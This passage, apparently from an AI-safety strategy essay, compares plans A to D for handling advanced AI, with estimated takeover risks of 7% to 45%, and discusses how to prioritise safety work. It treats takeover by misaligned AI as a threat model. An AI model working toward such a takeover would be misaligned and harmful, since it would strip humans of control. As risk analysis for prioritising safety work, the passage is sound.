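
| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover |
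|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The American government, which makes a longer lead a top security priority | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees at a company that mostly isn't | Very little | 45% | 45% |

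He gave the remaining 15% to a situation with no serious effort, where he put the chance of takeover at 75%. Together these figures imply a takeover risk of about 38%. The figures are his personal judgements about what people could do with the time and resources in each situation, and he did not derive them from a model.

Moving from plan D to plan C lowers the risk of takeover by 25 points, compared with 7 points for moving from C to B and 6 for moving from B to A. On these numbers, convincing the leaders of one company lowers the risk more than turning a national policy into an international one, and it is probably easier. Making plan C ten points more likely at the expense of plan D would lower the total risk by 2.5 points. Technical research that made takeover a tenth less likely under plan D would lower it by a similar amount, 2.0 points.

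But the numbers cover only one route. A careful company with a short lead does little to prevent war or a seizure of power, while an international agreement might do a lot to prevent war. Counting the other routes would therefore raise the value of moving from B to A, unless the agreement also concentrated power.

The plans may not cause all of the differences in risk either. Governments are most likely to reach a strong agreement after alarming accidents, and such accidents would suggest that alignment is hard. In that case the risk under plan A includes some unusually dangerous worlds, and the table understates how much an agreement would help. The table could also overstate the benefit, because a society wise enough to agree on a slowdown might have handled AI relatively well without one.

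Later estimates of the risk are higher. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for plan C, which it now defines as a lead of one to twelve months, calls takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 20%, even though the definition is slightly different and Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the AI Futures Project's plan, though his figure includes outcomes other than takeover. The order of the plans by risk is more believable than the size of the differences between their estimates.

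### Conditions that favour each kind of work

Work on a shared cause is likely to be the better choice when:

- the cause contributes strongly to most of the routes, including those that are hardest to defend against directly;
- people under pressure would soon find a way around any single safeguard;
- the person or organisation has unusual influence over the cause, as the head of a leading AI company does;
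- somebody is ready to use the time or information that the lever provides;
- the lever's design limits the power it gives to whoever operates it.

Work on a single route, or on a defence close to the harm, is likely to be better when:

- the route would stay open even if the cause disappeared, as misuse by terrorists probably would;
- the political causes are stuck, or so many people already work on them that one more makes little difference;
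- researchers can measure whether the defence works;
- the result would lower the safety tax or make verification possible, and so help the political work as well.
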